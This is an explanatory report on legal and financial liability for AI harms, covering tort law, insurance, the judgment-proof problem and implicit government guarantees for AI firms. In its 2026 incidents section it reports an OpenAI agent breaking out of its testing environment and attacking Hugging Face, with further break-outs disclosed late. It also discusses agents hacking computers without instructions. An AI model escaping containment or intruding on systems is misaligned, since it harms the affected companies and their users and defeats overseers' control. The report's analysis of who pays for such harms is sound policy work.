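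In a product liability case, the victim has to prove that the product was defective, not that the company was careless. But US courts usually treat a design as defective only if a reasonable alternative would have prevented the harm, so the victim may need much the same evidence as to prove carelessness. US courts also disagree about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims go ahead against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the suicide of a 14-year-old user. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, expressly covers software. It also helps victims who face excessive technical difficulty in proving a defect or its effects. Only individuals can claim under it, so a business that loses money has to sue on another legal basis.

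Causation is hard to prove because the developer usually holds the records of what its model did. The victim must normally show that the developer's system more likely than not caused the harm. If a fraudster could equally well have used any of three developers' models, the chance that a particular one was involved is only one in three, so the victim recovers nothing from any of the developers. California's Supreme Court made an exception in 1980 for women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken, and let them recover damages from the manufacturers in proportion to market share. Courts have rarely applied this rule to other products.

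The fraudster's role is a further obstacle for victims, because courts often treat a deliberate crime as the real cause of the harm and do not hold anyone earlier in the chain liable unless they should have foreseen it. A developer whose own tests showed that its model could help hackers would find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen such a crime. Such test results help victims, but they also give developers a reason to test less or to write less down.

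Existing law may not make clear who pays when an AI agent breaks into a company's computers without instructions from anyone. In such a case there is no criminal between the developer and the victim, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, is hard to apply because it covers people who access a computer intentionally. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a debate over whether to rely on that act, on the rules of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, or on a new federal law.

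Contracts protect the developer from many other losses. Software companies commonly cap a customer's claims at the past year's fees. OpenAI's 2025 terms for individual users set the cap at the greater of a year's fees or $100. Suppose a hospital pays $600,000 a year for a model that gives bad advice, and injured patients win $40 million from the hospital. Under a one-year cap, the hospital can recover only $600,000 from the developer. The patients never signed the contract, so they can still sue the developer directly, but they have little reason to if the hospital has already paid them.

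CrowdStrike, a security company, invoked such a limit after its faulty software update crashed millions of computers in July 2024. Delta Air Lines put its losses at about $500 million, but CrowdStrike's lawyers said the contract limited the company's liability to single-digit millions. Delta sued, partly for gross negligence, which such limits often do not cover, and a judge in Georgia let most of the case proceed in May 2025. Parametrix, an insurance company, estimated that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies $5.4 billion and that their insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of it, leaving them to bear most of the loss.

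Suppose hackers use a developer's model to black out a city, causing $10 billion of damage. Shops and offices lose $7 billion of sales, and injuries, fires and ruined equipment account for the other $3 billion. Courts in most US states rarely award negligence damages for purely financial losses, so the shops and offices probably have no claim. If lawyers put the chance of proving the remaining claims at 40%, the developer might settle for about $1.2 billion, or 12% of the total damage, even if it could afford to pay for all of it.

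### The judgment-proof problem

A developer that loses in court may still be unable to pay. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out how this affects a company's behaviour in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of care, H the harm an accident would do, and A the company's assets. Society is best off when the company chooses the x that minimises x + p(x)H. The company cannot lose more than it owns, so it instead minimises x + p(x)min(A, H). When A is less than H, the company spends too little on care.

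For instance, a company with $40 billion might cut the chance of a $100 billion accident from 5% to 2% with a $2 billion safety programme.

| | Society | The company |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the programme | $5bn | $2bn |
| Expected loss with the programme | $2bn | $0.8bn |
| Saving | $3bn | $1.2bn |
| Cost of the programme | $2bn | $2bn |
| Net result | gains $1bn | loses $0.8bn |

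The company declines a programme that is worth more than it costs. A three-percentage-point fall in the risk would save the company $2 billion only if it had at least about $67 billion in assets.

That threshold assumes strict liability, under which the company pays for an accident however careful it was. Shavell found that a negligence rule can work better when companies have limited assets. If a court considers the programme reasonable care, a company that adopts it owes nothing even if the accident happens. Adopting the programme then removes the company's entire 5% chance of losing everything, which is worth $2 billion to a company with $40 billion. But the court has to know that the programme was available and would have worked, which is a lot to expect when the safety research is new.

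Gaps in the law have the same effect as a lack of money. If a company with unlimited assets expects to pay for 12% of the harm, as in the blackout, the programme saves it only $360 million. The company would spend $2 billion on the programme only if it expected to pay for at least two-thirds of the harm.

A judgment-proof company also has little reason to buy enough insurance. Full cover for a 5% chance of a $100 billion accident would cost at least $5 billion, and $3 billion of that would insure harm beyond what the company could pay for. A later section considers whether governments should require developers to buy cover.

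A victim cannot claim a developer's leased chips or pledged collateral. Two developers with the same computing power can therefore have very different amounts to lose.

Cristian Trout thinks people overstate this problem. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* he objects that the simple model counts only a company's current financial assets and omits its future profits, what it would lose in bankruptcy, and whatever its managers value besides money. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash against an accident. He thinks the race for market share is at least as important.

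A company like Anthropic has a market value several times its cash because investors expect future profits. Its owners would lose all of that value in a bankruptcy, which gives them a stronger reason to be careful than the cash alone suggests. But managers may cut safety work to protect those profits if they think that falling behind would ruin the company sooner than an accident would.

### Which developers could pay $20 billion

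Trout also used the main developers' mid-2025 finances to assess whether each could survive an unexpected $20 billion liability. He now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which helps insurers price AI risks, so he has a professional interest in the subject. He says he finished the research before he joined and that the company did not fund it. His finding that a lack of assets is not the main problem surprised him and goes against his earlier work.

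He chose $20 billion because he believed it was about the most a single company could insure commercially, but accidents can cost more. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, puts the worldwide cost of the CrowdStrike outage at tens of billions of dollars and the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States at about $16 trillion.

Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon passed easily, with assets and revenues in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Trout thought the smaller start-ups, such as Mistral (about $30 million in annualised revenue) and Cohere (about $100 million), would probably go bankrupt. Most of what they owned was software and expertise, which creditors cannot easily sell, and their staff could leave. xAI had little revenue but was backed by Elon Musk's fortune.

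He was least sure about OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic was valued at about $60 billion, but a $20 billion claim would have been ten times its annualised revenue of about $2 billion. OpenAI was valued at about $300 billion but was losing billions a year. Either could have paid by raising money, provided the accident had not frightened its investors.

Anthropic and OpenAI would both pass in late 2026. Anthropic had about $248 billion after its share sales, and OpenAI had more than $130 billion. But each would need new money sooner if it had to pay a claim. The dates below assume that Anthropic's revenue stays at its third-quarter pace while it meets all its computing commitments, and that OpenAI keeps losing $10.9 billion a quarter.

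| | Money lasts until, with no claim | After a $20bn claim | After a $100bn claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | end of 2030 | about September 2030 | mid-2029 |
| OpenAI | autumn 2029 | spring 2029 | mid-2027 |

A $20 billion accident would thus set Anthropic back by less than four months. But an accident bad enough to produce $100 billion of claims would probably also drive customers away. If Anthropic's revenue also halved immediately, its money would run out around August 2028, a year and a half after courts might start hearing the first cases. Claimants would then be competing with Anthropic's suppliers to be paid.

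Even if a developer belongs to a rich corporate group, its victims may not be able to claim the group's money, because limited liability protects a parent company as well as an individual investor. If a subsidiary runs the dangerous system, victims can normally collect only from the subsidiary's assets, unless they prove that the parent was itself at fault or persuade a court to disregard the separation between the companies. For example, xAI is now part of SpaceX, but people harmed by xAI's systems could not automatically recover compensation from SpaceX.

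### When the victims have to share

In the earlier bankruptcy example, $20 billion had to cover $200 billion of unsecured claims, so suppliers and bondholders recovered 10 cents on the dollar. If an accident adds $100 billion of victims' claims, which are also unsecured, the same $20 billion has to cover $300 billion. Each unsecured creditor then recovers less than 7 cents on the dollar, and the victims collect $6.7 billion in total.

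The accident also cuts what the other creditors recover, from $16 billion to $10.7 billion for suppliers and from $4 billion to $2.7 billion for bondholders. Lenders who expect this will ask for collateral, which leaves even less for victims.

People injured by asbestos have recovered this little. Johns-Manville, an American manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of their claims, and the court approved a trust to pay them. The trust paid in full at first, but it ran short as more people fell ill, and for years it paid only about 5% to 10% of a claim's value. Harm from AI could also emerge slowly, for example if stolen medical records resurfaced years later. A court would then have to decide how much money to hold back for people who do not yet know they are victims.

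Insurance could leave victims much better off, because the money from a liability policy generally goes to them and not to the company's other creditors. If the developer in the example had $20 billion of cover, its victims would collect that first and still have $80 billion of claims in the bankruptcy. They would receive about $25.7 billion in total, nearly four times as much as without the policy.

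### What insurance covers

Developers cannot buy anything close to that much insurance for AI accidents. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks through the broker Aon, though one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million would pay only 1.5% of a $20 billion claim.

According to the same report, OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to settle large lawsuits, and Anthropic was using its own funds for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. When a company insures itself this way, its shareholders bear the loss, and perhaps they should, but the victims depend entirely on the company staying solvent. Trout also reports that insurers were reluctant to cover the two developers' multibillion-dollar lawsuits, even though the harms involved were far smaller than a catastrophe.

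Most developers' cover comes from policies that insurers designed for other purposes. General liability insurance can pay if an AI system inside a physical product injures someone or damages property. Professional liability insurance mainly covers claims from customers who lose money because a service was faulty. Some cyber policies might pay if a developer's agent made a data breach worse. Few of these policies mention AI, so insurers and developers can dispute whether a policy covers a particular harm, and courts tend to read ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favour. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, brokers expected in 2025 that existing policies would cover most of the harms AI had caused so far, such as false statements by chatbots.

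Insurance may cover little or none of the harm from a large accident. Policies almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure, so they probably wouldn't cover the blackout. They also limit what the insurer pays for a single mistake, however many people sue. If a developer's policy has a limit of $5 million per claim and one data breach leads 100,000 customers to file 50 lawsuits, the insurer pays at most $5 million in total.

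Insurers have also begun to exclude AI claims from ordinary policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for many US insurers, introduced generative AI exclusions that insurers can choose to add to general liability policies from January 2026. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from some policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion at that time.

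If a developer's own insurance excludes a loss, its shareholders bear that loss while the company can pay, and its victims bear it once the company cannot. Exclusions in the policies of ordinary businesses may matter more. A shop that buys property insurance expects it to pay after a fire, whoever started it. The insurer can then sue the person responsible to get its money back. If the policy excludes fires that involve AI, the shop has to seek compensation from the developer without an insurer's help.

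A catastrophe could make insurers withdraw much faster. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost them $32.5 billion, they restricted terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Banks often require such cover before they lend, so construction projects stalled, and Congress agreed to share future losses. Trout thinks an AI catastrophe could lead to the same sequence. Taxpayers would then share the risk of later accidents because nobody had priced the risk of the first one in advance.

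Some large companies, including Google and Microsoft, insure themselves through a captive, a subsidiary whose only customer is its parent. A captive can set money aside and buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, but the group still bears any loss that isn't reinsured. A captive is also a weak check on safety, because the people who set the premiums work for the company it insures.

### Punitive damages for a catastrophe that has not happened

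No developer could pay for harm on the scale of the pandemic. Anthropic's $248 billion would cover less than 2% of a $16 trillion loss, and a severe enough catastrophe would leave no courts to order payment. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay before such a catastrophe. Courts would award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, when a smaller accident shows that the developer also risked causing harm too large to compensate.

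Suppose a developer releases an agent with a 10% chance of causing a $50 million accident and a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The developer could pay at most $200 billion, so a catastrophe would leave $9.8 trillion unpaid. At 1-in-10,000 odds, that is an expected cost to the public of $980 million. Courts can collect it only if the smaller accident happens, and the chance of that is 10%, so the punitive award has to be ten times as large, or $9.8 billion.

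A developer that expects such an award has a reason to make the catastrophe less likely, even if the company would not survive to pay for the catastrophe itself. If better safeguards cut the chance to 1 in 20,000, the award falls by half. The developer also pays the award while it still has money.

Weil's proposal would require large changes in the law. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and he would allow them without either. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards more than nine times the victim's actual loss would be constitutional. The award in the example is 196 times the loss. Capped at nine times, it would be $450 million, less than 5% of what the calculation requires. The Court also held in 2007 that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case, which would include nearly everyone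 at risk in a future catastrophe. A legislature could create a separate charge that avoided some of these limits, but that would be closer to a tax than to ordinary tort law.

The court would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. If one expert puts it at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in 100,000, the award is either $9.8 billion or $980 million, and the court would have no past cases to check either figure against. Juries already make rough estimates, such as the future earnings of an injured child, but they have years of wage data to start from. An award based on too high an estimate could bankrupt a careful company, and one based on too low an estimate could have little effect on a reckless one.

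Some dangers cause no smaller harm before a disaster. A misbehaving agent may well damage one company before it damages a thousand, so someone could sue over the smaller harm first. But someone who uses a model to design a pathogen may cause no harm until the first outbreak. Weil's method also gives developers a strong reason to hide small accidents, since each one could cost them billions, so it would work only alongside strict duties to report them.

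Despite these problems, the proposal addresses a gap that larger cash reserves cannot close. It also suits the developers of late 2026 better than those of 2024, because OpenAI and Anthropic could now pay a $9.8 billion award, though a small start-up still could not.

### Who paid in 2026, and who may be spared

In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent broke out of its testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that OpenAI and other developers later disclosed further break-outs, often weeks or months after they happened and sometimes only because independent researchers had found them.

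A company in Hugging Face's position pays first. Its staff have to find out what the intruder touched, replace passwords and keys, and warn users, who then have to check their own systems. The company can ask the developer to reimburse it, claim on a cyber insurance policy, or sue. The hacking law lets a victim sue over losses of at least $5,000 in a year, but the question of intent remains unresolved. A developer that wants to protect its reputation may prefer to settle quietly, which would leave the legal question open for the next victim. Users who lost only a few hours of work are the least likely to be compensated.

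Another incident in 2026 involved the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When a government system is the target, taxpayers pay to investigate and repair it unless the government recovers the money from the developer. The people whose records are at risk may also face costs that don't appear in any public budget.

Late disclosure makes these problems worse. A victim who learns of a break-in after four months may find that the computer logs are gone. Many cyber policies also pay only if the insurer receives prompt notice.

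The US government first threatened AI developers, then discussed legal relief for companies. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October President Trump's AI task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The task force met again on 12 November, but accounts differ on whom it wanted to spare. CNA, citing an administration spokesperson, reports that it discussed ways for operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, to reveal attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences. *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* (Geller) describes a request that regulators take no enforcement action against companies whose defences an AI-driven attack has overwhelmed.

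Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, gives a broader version. An unnamed official said the task force had urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension, to encourage AI companies themselves to report serious incidents.

A bank that took reasonable precautions and still suffered an AI-driven attack is a victim, and sparing it a fine does not reduce the developer's responsibility. Sparing the developer would remove one of the few penalties it faces. In either case, an agency can only decline to enforce its own rules. It cannot cancel a lawsuit by someone who was harmed, and only legislation could give a developer general protection from such suits. Regulatory relief would still affect victims indirectly, because they often rely on what regulators' investigations uncover.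 But if relief leads companies to report incidents they would have hidden, some victims will learn that they have a claim.

State law has mostly dealt with disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to report their safeguards and protects whistleblowers. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, but the act gives victims no new right to sue. An earlier Californian bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made developers more clearly liable for certain catastrophic harms. Trout would make them liable for such harms even without proof of negligence, as the law already does for nuclear power. The aim is for insurers to work on preventing accidents instead of disputing blame.

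Early versions of another Californian bill, SB 813, would by contrast have let private bodies certify AI systems and helped the developers of certified systems defend lawsuits over injury and property damage. Who bears the loss would depend on how strong that help was. With a complete defence, victims of a certified system would recover nothing from its developer, even if the developer had $500 billion. With a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, victims could still win by producing evidence that it had not, but they would have to find that evidence in the developer's own records.

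In the safety example, a certified developer with a complete defence would save nothing by spending $2 billion to make an accident less likely, so it would spend the money only if the certifier insisted. The pressure to spend on safety, which now comes from the threat of a lawsuit, would have to come from a certifier paid by the developers it inspects.

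## What an implicit guarantee is, and whether AI developers have one

A firm has an implicit guarantee if lenders or shareholders expect the state to step in when it fails, even though nothing obliges the state to, and that expectation affects the price of the firm's debt or shares. Lenders charge the firm less interest, and shareholders pay more for its shares.

Suppose a bank lends a developer $1 billion for a year and sees a 5% chance that the developer will fail and repay only 40 cents on the dollar. The bank expects to lose $30 million, so it has to charge three percentage points more than it would charge a perfectly safe borrower. If it thinks the government would repay it in two out of three such failures, despite never having promised to, its expected loss drops to $10 million and it needs to charge only one extra point. This saves the developer $20 million in interest.

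Lenders can be wrong about whether a government will rescue a firm. In March 2008 the Federal Reserve lent about $29 billion to help JPMorgan Chase take over Bear Stearns, a failing investment bank. Many lenders expected similar help for Lehman Brothers, a larger investment bank, but the government let it go bankrupt six months later. A government can also rescue a firm that nobody expected it to rescue, in which case the firm will not have been able to borrow more cheaply beforehand.

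### How it differs from other public support

An explicit guarantee is a legal commitment. For example, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation insures up to $250,000 per depositor at each insured bank, and the banks pay premiums for this coverage. A firm with an implicit guarantee pays no premium, and the government's budget shows no cost until a rescue happens.

A firm receives a subsidy whether or not it is in trouble. A tax credit for a new data centre makes the owner richer and so a little less likely to fail, but it gives lenders nothing to collect if the owner does fail. Under a public contract, the government pays for goods or services. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. If the department paid $200 million for work worth $120 million, the other $80 million would be a subsidy.

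Relief for victims goes to the people a firm has harmed, but it can also protect the firm. Within two weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed a law that gave airlines $5 billion in compensation and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees. The law also created a fund that eventually paid about $7 billion to injured people and the families of the dead. Anyone who took money from the fund had to give up the right to sue the airlines. Public money for the victims of an AI accident would protect the developer in the same way if it came with that condition.

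| | When the public pays | Who has a legal right to the money |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit guarantee | the borrower defaults | the lender |
| Implicit guarantee | the borrower fails and the government decides to help | nobody |
| Subsidy | the firm meets the conditions, even in good times | the firm |
| Public contract | the firm delivers | the firm |
| Relief for victims | people suffer harm | the victims, if a law provides for it |

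### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

The standard example of an implicit guarantee is that of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two American mortgage companies, before 2008. Congress created them to buy home loans from banks, which gave the banks money for new loans, and private shareholders later came to own both. The companies raised money by selling bonds, which stated that the US government did not guarantee the debt. Investors largely ignored this statement because the companies had a public mission, tax privileges and a small credit line at the Treasury.

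Federal Reserve economist Wayne Passmore estimated in *The GSE Implicit Subsidy and the Value of Government Ambiguity* (2005) that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac borrowed at interest rates about 0.4 percentage points lower than they would have paid as ordinary private firms. That advantage would be worth about $6 billion a year on the roughly $1.5 trillion of debt they had by 2007. Passmore found that the advantage lowered mortgage rates by only about 0.07 percentage points, so much of the benefit went to shareholders.

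In September 2008, after heavy losses on mortgages, the government took control of both companies and promised each up to $100 billion, a limit it later raised. Together they eventually drew about $191 billion. They paid their bondholders on time, but their ordinary shares lost nearly all their value. An implicit guarantee can therefore protect a firm's lenders without protecting its shareholders. The companies have since paid the government more than $300 billion in dividends, but nobody could have counted on that in 2008, and taxpayers had carried the risk for decades without being paid for it.

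No AI developer has a federal charter or a credit line at the Treasury. Investors who expect a rescue of OpenAI or Anthropic have to infer it from what officials say and do, and from how much damage a failure would cause. Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Federal Reserve, gave the usual argument for rescues in 2010 testimony quoted by Common Dreams (2026). He said governments rescue firms considered too big to fail because a disorderly failure would cost the economy much more than preventing it.

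### Covert bailouts and the permitting bill

A government can help a failing firm without giving it money. In the savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s, American regulators relaxed accounting rules so that insolvent mortgage lenders could stay open, which postponed the expense and let the losses grow. After that crisis, the law professor Cheryl Block distinguished overt bailouts, such as cash and credit guarantees, from covert ones. A covert bailout supports a distressed business through looser regulation, tax relief or protection from competition, and its form hides its purpose and who benefits.

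Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer apply this idea to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*. The Senate passed the bill by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November 2026, the House followed by 249 to 176 on 1 December, and President Trump has promised to sign it (Blum 2026, *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*). The bill speeds up permits for energy projects such as power lines, pipelines and solar farms, narrows environmental reviews and limits lawsuits. Little of it is about data centres, but Blum calls it "very much a data center bill" because a shortage of power is their biggest obstacle.

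The bill's supporters say it protects the public from the costs of AI. It would direct federal regulators to make large data centres pay for their own electricity and for the grid upgrades they need. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) reports an estimate from the office of Martin Heinrich, one of the bill's Democratic authors, that data centres could contribute about $55 billion to transmission costs over ten years, about $35 billion more than under current policy. Senate Majority Leader John Thune said the average household would save hundreds of dollars a year (WXXI News, *Senate passes bipartisan energy bill amid environmental concerns*, 2026). Some climate advocates back the bill because wind and solar farms need new power lines that are hard to get approved. Other environmental groups, including the Sierra Club, oppose it.

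Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer object that data centres would not have to pay upfront. A utility would need only "reasonable financial assurances" that it could recover its costs from a data centre's owner or operator, which is often a shell company. If the data centre closed and a shell company with no other assets had provided collateral for only part of those costs, the utility's other customers or its shareholders could have to pay the rest. A full guarantee from a company as rich as Microsoft would nearly remove that risk. How much the rule protects households will depend on which assurances regulators accept.

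By Block's definition, the bill is only partly a covert bailout. It would help wind farms and gas pipelines as well as data centres, and it would help successful companies at least as much as distressed ones, since a faster permit does little for a company that cannot pay this year's interest. OpenAI and Anthropic each had well over $100 billion when Congress voted, so they didn't need rescuing. The bill is closer to a subsidy for building, although weak assurances would leave the public with some of the losses after a failure. It does not make a rescue of the developers' lenders more likely, except perhaps as a sign of how much Congress and the president want the building to continue.

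Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer see it as one of several such signs. They also cite a move by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, to exempt some data-centre debt from important rules. The exemption could make risky debt easier to sell, and a government that had encouraged people to buy that debt might find it harder to let them lose money.

### What OpenAI asked for, and the answers it got

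In a letter dated 27 October 2025, OpenAI asked the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for federal support for AI infrastructure. According to Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman backs away from OpenAI's statements* (2025), the letter proposed extending a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, AI server production, and grid equipment such as transformers. It also asked for grants, loans and loan guarantees to expand American production of electrical equipment.

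The tax credit would have helped data-centre owners directly. It is worth 35% of a qualifying investment, so a $10 billion project could have received up to $3.5 billion. The owner would have received this subsidy whether or not it later failed. The loan guarantees were for manufacturers. If a transformer factory defaulted, the government would repay the factory's lenders, but it would pay nothing under such a guarantee if OpenAI stopped paying for a data centre.

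OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, went further at a Wall Street Journal conference on 5 November, saying that a "backstop" could lower the cost of financing and let a company borrow more against the same project. Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree* reports that she answered "Exactly" when the Journal asked whether she meant a federal backstop.

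A guarantee could have both effects she described. Without one, lenders might lend $6 billion for a $10 billion data centre at 9% interest, and its owner would have to provide the other $4 billion. With a federal guarantee, they might lend $9 billion at 5%. The owner would then provide only $1 billion and pay $450 million of interest a year instead of $540 million, but the government could lose up to $9 billion.

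Friar took back the remark that evening. She wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point". The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions.

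But in an interview released that week, Altman had told the economist Tyler Cowen that he expected the government to end up as the insurer of last resort for AI. He explained on 6 November that he had meant catastrophes, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and not OpenAI's debts. The distinction is reasonable, since a government would have to respond to a blackout whoever had caused it. Still, he rejected public backing only for a financial failure, and expected the public to absorb much of the harm from a large enough accident.

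David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said there would be no federal bailout for AI because the country had at least five major developers, and others would replace one that failed. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) reported that anonymous officials said on 7 November that the administration had no plans to consider a backstop. Sacks's argument works well if one developer fails through its own mistakes, but it is much weaker if investors lose confidence in all the major developers at once.

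In a letter of 18 November published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the head of the science office, whether anyone in the administration had prepared "an explicit or implicit backstop" for an AI company. She also asked for the dates of any meetings about one and gave them until 1 December to reply. The White House does not appear to have published an answer. Warren suggested that OpenAI might be deliberately entangling itself with the government and the economy to force a rescue. She described the loan guarantees as potential support for OpenAI's data centres, while Tom's Hardware describes a narrower request for guarantees for equipment manufacturers.

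Leicht also thinks OpenAI gains from seeming too big to fail, but doubts that a bailout is its main aim. The impression helps it argue for favourable policies and reassures the partners and lenders it needs for risky projects. He thinks Friar's remark damaged that impression because it led officials to rule out a bailout in public, ending an ambiguity that had been useful.

He gives political reasons to believe them. The carmakers that the government rescued in 2008–09 employed many people in Michigan, an important state in elections, while OpenAI employs few people, mostly in California. The government rescued the aircraft maker Lockheed in 1971 because the armed forces depended on it. Someone could make a similar case for AI, but a collapse in AI revenue would make people doubt the technology's importance. AI is also unpopular, and Blum reports growing public anger at it in the November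 2026 midterms.

In August 2026, Jeff Schmid of the Kansas City Fed publicly asked whether AI was becoming too big to fail. He suggested comparing AI spending with earlier booms and warned that trouble in such a concentrated sector could spread to the whole economy (Stanciuc, 2026). He promised no help, but lenders could reasonably take his question as a sign that officials had begun to worry about the effects of a failure.

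### The president and Nvidia

Three months later President Trump called for Nvidia to reinstate its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Vice President JD Vance helped make the case to the board, according to an Associated Press story that WFTV ran as *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. Huang had resigned in November 2026 amid national-security concerns, and AI shares had fallen sharply. The Financial Times put Nvidia's loss of market value at $1.5 trillion, according to Common Dreams. The board turned down Huang's offer to return, then reinstated him on 23 November.

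The White House confirmed to Mollman that the president had played a part in Jensen Huang's reinstatement (*Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*). Nvidia said its board had received input from senior levels of government and was confident that Huang posed no national-security risk. Nvidia's shares rose 31% that day.

Trump's motive was at least partly economic. When CNBC asked whether the stock market had influenced him, he said "Probably so" but that the long term mattered more (Business Standard, *Jensen Huang's return shows the lengths Trump will go*). *Too big to fail* (Curi, Caputo and Isenstadt, 2026) quotes a person familiar with the discussions who called Huang himself "too big to fail". On 3 December Trump wrote that he did not want to preside over "a Financial Collapse" (The American Conservative, *Trump’s Big Bet on Jensen Huang*). He also had money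 at stake, and gained up to $15 million from the rise in Nvidia's shares.

Common Dreams quotes an Axios reporter who called this "a de facto bailout of the AI industry". If so, it was an unusual one, because Nvidia supplies chips to AI developers and is not a frontier developer itself, could pay its debts, and received no public money. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump's Nvidia intervention raises questions about corporate impunity* (2026) compares the case with General Motors, whose chief executive the Obama administration pushed out as a condition of further aid. Nvidia got its chief executive back. The Korea Times' *Chips too big to fail* (2026), an opinion column, argues that the new kind of rescue is more dangerous, partly because it had no apparent cost to the government.

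The episode is good evidence that this president will use his office to stop a fall in AI shares, but much weaker evidence that he would repay a developer's lenders. Phoning a board is free and needs no vote in Congress, while OpenAI's operating losses alone were almost $11 billion a quarter. The rise in Nvidia's shares doesn't prove that investors expect public support either, since many of them thought the company would do better under Huang.

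### How economists measure an expected rescue

The extra interest that lenders charge for the risk of default is roughly

s = p × (1 − b) × L

where p is the yearly chance that the firm would fail without help, b is the chance that the government would then repay its lenders, and L is the share of their money they would otherwise lose. In the bank's loan at the start of this section, p was 5%, b was two-thirds and L was 60%, so s was 1%.

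Economists can observe s but not b. A firm with a 1.7% chance of failure and no hope of rescue would also pay about 1%, so economists need independent evidence of how risky a firm is.

Credit ratings can be used to estimate how much expected government support lowers a bank's borrowing costs. Agencies such as Moody's and Fitch have often given a large bank two ratings, one based on its own finances and one that includes the help they expect from its government. The difference is called the uplift, and economists can look up how much less interest borrowers with the higher rating usually pay. Using this method in *Quantifying Structural Subsidy Values for Systemically Important Financial Institutions* (2013), Kenichi Ueda and Beatrice Weder di Mauro estimated that expected support lowered large banks' interest rates by about 0.6 percentage points at the end of 2007 and 0.8 points at the end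 of 2009. The method assumes that the agencies judge support correctly and that lenders agree with them.

Estimates can vary widely with the method and the year. The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* of April 2014 estimated that the implicit subsidy to the largest banks in 2011–12 was $15 billion to $70 billion a year in the United States and $90 billion to $300 billion in the euro area.

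Another approach compares the borrowing costs of large banks with those of smaller banks that seem equally risky. The US Government Accountability Office did this with 42 statistical models in 2014. In all 42, large banks borrowed more cheaply than smaller ones in 2008 and 2009, but in more than half, they paid more from 2011 to 2013. Large banks can also borrow more cheaply because their bonds are easier to resell, so researchers who ignore this can mistake an ordinary advantage of size for a guarantee.

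*The Decline of Too Big to Fail* (Antje Berndt, Darrell Duffie and Yichao Zhu, 2025) compares what lenders charged the largest US banks before and after Lehman's bankruptcy, at the same estimated risk of insolvency. Lenders charged much more afterwards, which implies that they had come to expect fewer rescues. To illustrate with invented numbers, if a bank has a 1% yearly chance of insolvency and lenders would lose 60% without a rescue, a fall in the expected chance of rescue from 70% to 30% would raise the extra interest from 0.18 to 0.42 percentage points. The study suggests that an implicit guarantee can shrink when governments change the rules for failing firms, though the estimate depends on measuring each bank's insolvency risk correctly.

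Economists can also watch how prices react to news. In September 1984 the US Comptroller of the Currency told Congress that the eleven largest banks were too big to fail. Maureen O'Hara and Wayne Shaw found in *Deposit Insurance and Wealth Effects* (1990) that share prices rose at the banks investors thought he meant and fell at other banks. News about a rescue is the best test when nothing else about the firm changes at the same time, so the reinstatement of Nvidia's chief executive is a poor one.

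### What lenders charge AI companies

Credit default swaps give a daily price for the risk that a borrower defaults. At a spread of 100 basis points, insuring a debt costs 1% of the insured amount each year. On 25 November 2026, the five-year spread for CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, was 1,314 basis points, according to *KI-Schulden* (2026), citing Reuters data. Insuring $1 million of its debt would have cost $131,400 a year.

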